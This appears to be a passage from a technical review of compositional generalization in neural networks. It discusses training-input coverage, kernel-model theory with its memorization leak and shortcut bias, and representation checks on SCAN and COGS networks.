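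Some tasks remain hard even when a model trains on most of the possible inputs. If x₂ also feeds directly into the second step, two pairs with the same b are interchangeable only if they have the same x₂. On this task, a Transformer trained on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible inputs reached 96 percent accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data. Its hidden states grouped inputs by b and x₂ together rather than by b alone. A researcher who saw only the accuracy might assume the network had learned the intermediate step in a reusable form.

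### Interchangeable operations

Coverage depends on which structures a researcher treats as interchangeable. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* measures how many COGS test items are covered as it merges more of the training structures. Merging argument positions raises coverage from zero to nearly complete for the seven cases in which a noun changes its role. The five cases with isolated words stay at zero until a separate operation connects those words to sentences. But the coarsest merging covers 76 percent of all test items with only two sentence templates, so coverage can also be high because the analysis has discarded necessary distinctions.

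*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* studies whole sequences of operations, whereas Chang and colleagues study new inputs to a fixed task. In one experiment, the operations were six random one-to-one tables, and every sequence of them computed a different function. Transformers trained only on final outputs got 0 percent of new sequences right, even with just two operations per sequence.

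Other experiments used operations such as sorting letters and keeping only the vowels. Different sequences of these operations often have the same effect, and accuracy rose from about zero to roughly 80 percent as more of the test sequences had an equivalent in training. A network can therefore appear to compose operations when it has only learned that a new sequence has the same effect as a familiar one.

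Networks trained to write out each intermediate result scored almost perfectly on the random tables. They had evidently learned to apply single operations in new orders, but this doesn't show that they could chain two operations without writing out the result of the first.

### What fixed representations allow

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analyse *kernel models*, which keep their representations of the inputs fixed and train only the final weights that turn them into an output. For a new input x, such a model computes

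f(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i)

where the x_i are the training inputs, the a_i are learned numbers and K measures the similarity of two representations. The theory assumes that similarity depends only on how many components two inputs share. A red square is then exactly as similar to a red circle as to a blue square.

This assumption has a strong consequence for inputs with two components, z₁ and z₂. A new combination shares at most one component with any training example. Let K₀ be the similarity of inputs that share nothing and K₁ that of inputs that share one component. Each training example then contributes a_i K₀, plus a_i(K₁ − K₀) if it shares z₁ or z₂. Grouping these terms gives

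f(x) = c + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

where c is a constant. So the model can only add a value for each component. On training examples it can also use a value for the exact combination, which allows it to memorize any training set. With three or more components, it can use values for smaller combinations that occurred in training.

A model of this kind can in principle learn to add two numbers represented by symbols. It can't learn to decide whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B belong to one group, D and E to another, and the pairs A–B, D–E, A–E and D–B are all missing from training. Whatever values the model has learned,

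f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B)

If a positive output means "same group" and a negative one means "different group", the left side should be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. The contradiction remains even if the training pairs logically determine all four answers.

### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

A model can also fail on tasks that it could solve by addition. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one such failure a *memorization leak*. Training tends to spread an answer over all the available values, including the one for the exact combination, which is missing for a new input. On a class of addition tasks, the model's answer is the correct sum multiplied by

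m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of values that appear with every other value in training, and S, which is at most 0.5, measures how strongly the representation encodes single components. If S is 0.4 and p is 1, m is 0.67, so the model answers 2.67 for 3 + 1. Increasing p to 4 raises m to 0.89. If S is 0.5, there is no leak because the representation doesn't encode combinations at all. This fits Uselis and colleagues' result that exactly additive states need only two training combinations per value.

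The other failure is *shortcut bias*. It can arise in a task where a context decides which of two features gives the answer. The answer is the category of the first feature in context 1 and the category of the second in context 2. Training leaves out every input whose first feature is in category 2 and whose second is in category 1. Among the remaining inputs, two thirds of the answers in context 1 are category 1, and two thirds of the answers in context 2 are category 2. A model that relies mostly on the context therefore does fairly well in training. On the missing inputs, the correct answer is category 2 in context 1 and category 1 in context 2, so the same shortcut is always wrong.

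Lippl and Stachenfeld found signs of both failures in three kinds of deep image-recognition network. When the networks added numbers represented by images, their answers for new combinations were too close to zero, and more varied training data mostly reduced the error. On the hardest version of the context task, accuracy was below chance, as the theory predicts. This is more informative about the cause than accuracy at chance would be, because it suggests that the network has learned a wrong rule. But the theory gives no numerical bounds for deep networks, and the researchers did not test language models or outputs of varying length.

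### Checking the assumptions

Deep networks normally change their hidden states during training, so the kernel theory's limits need not apply to them. One can check this for Lake and Baroni's SCAN network. Neither "run" and "look" nor "run" and "jump" share any words, so a representation that fits the theory should make both pairs equally similar. In the network, the cosine similarity was 0.73 for "run" and "look" and 0.15 for "run" and "jump". Its final states therefore don't meet the theory's condition, so the theory's result about additive answers can't be used to explain why the network failed on "jump twice".

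To test the coverage principle on a two-step task, a researcher could look for hidden states that group interchangeable fragments together, then swap states within a group to see whether the output stays the same. Chang and colleagues found such groups and used activation patching to confirm that the hidden states where these groups appear affect the answer.

No one has yet made a comparable check for the parser that Shaw and colleagues compiled. Researchers could take a Transformer that has learned to interpret "jump twice" from examples with many other verbs, and look for a state that marks a complete phrase regardless of its verb. Finding such a state, and showing that it controls the output, would suggest that the network had learned something like the rule NT → NT twice. However, a network could also solve the test without building a parse.
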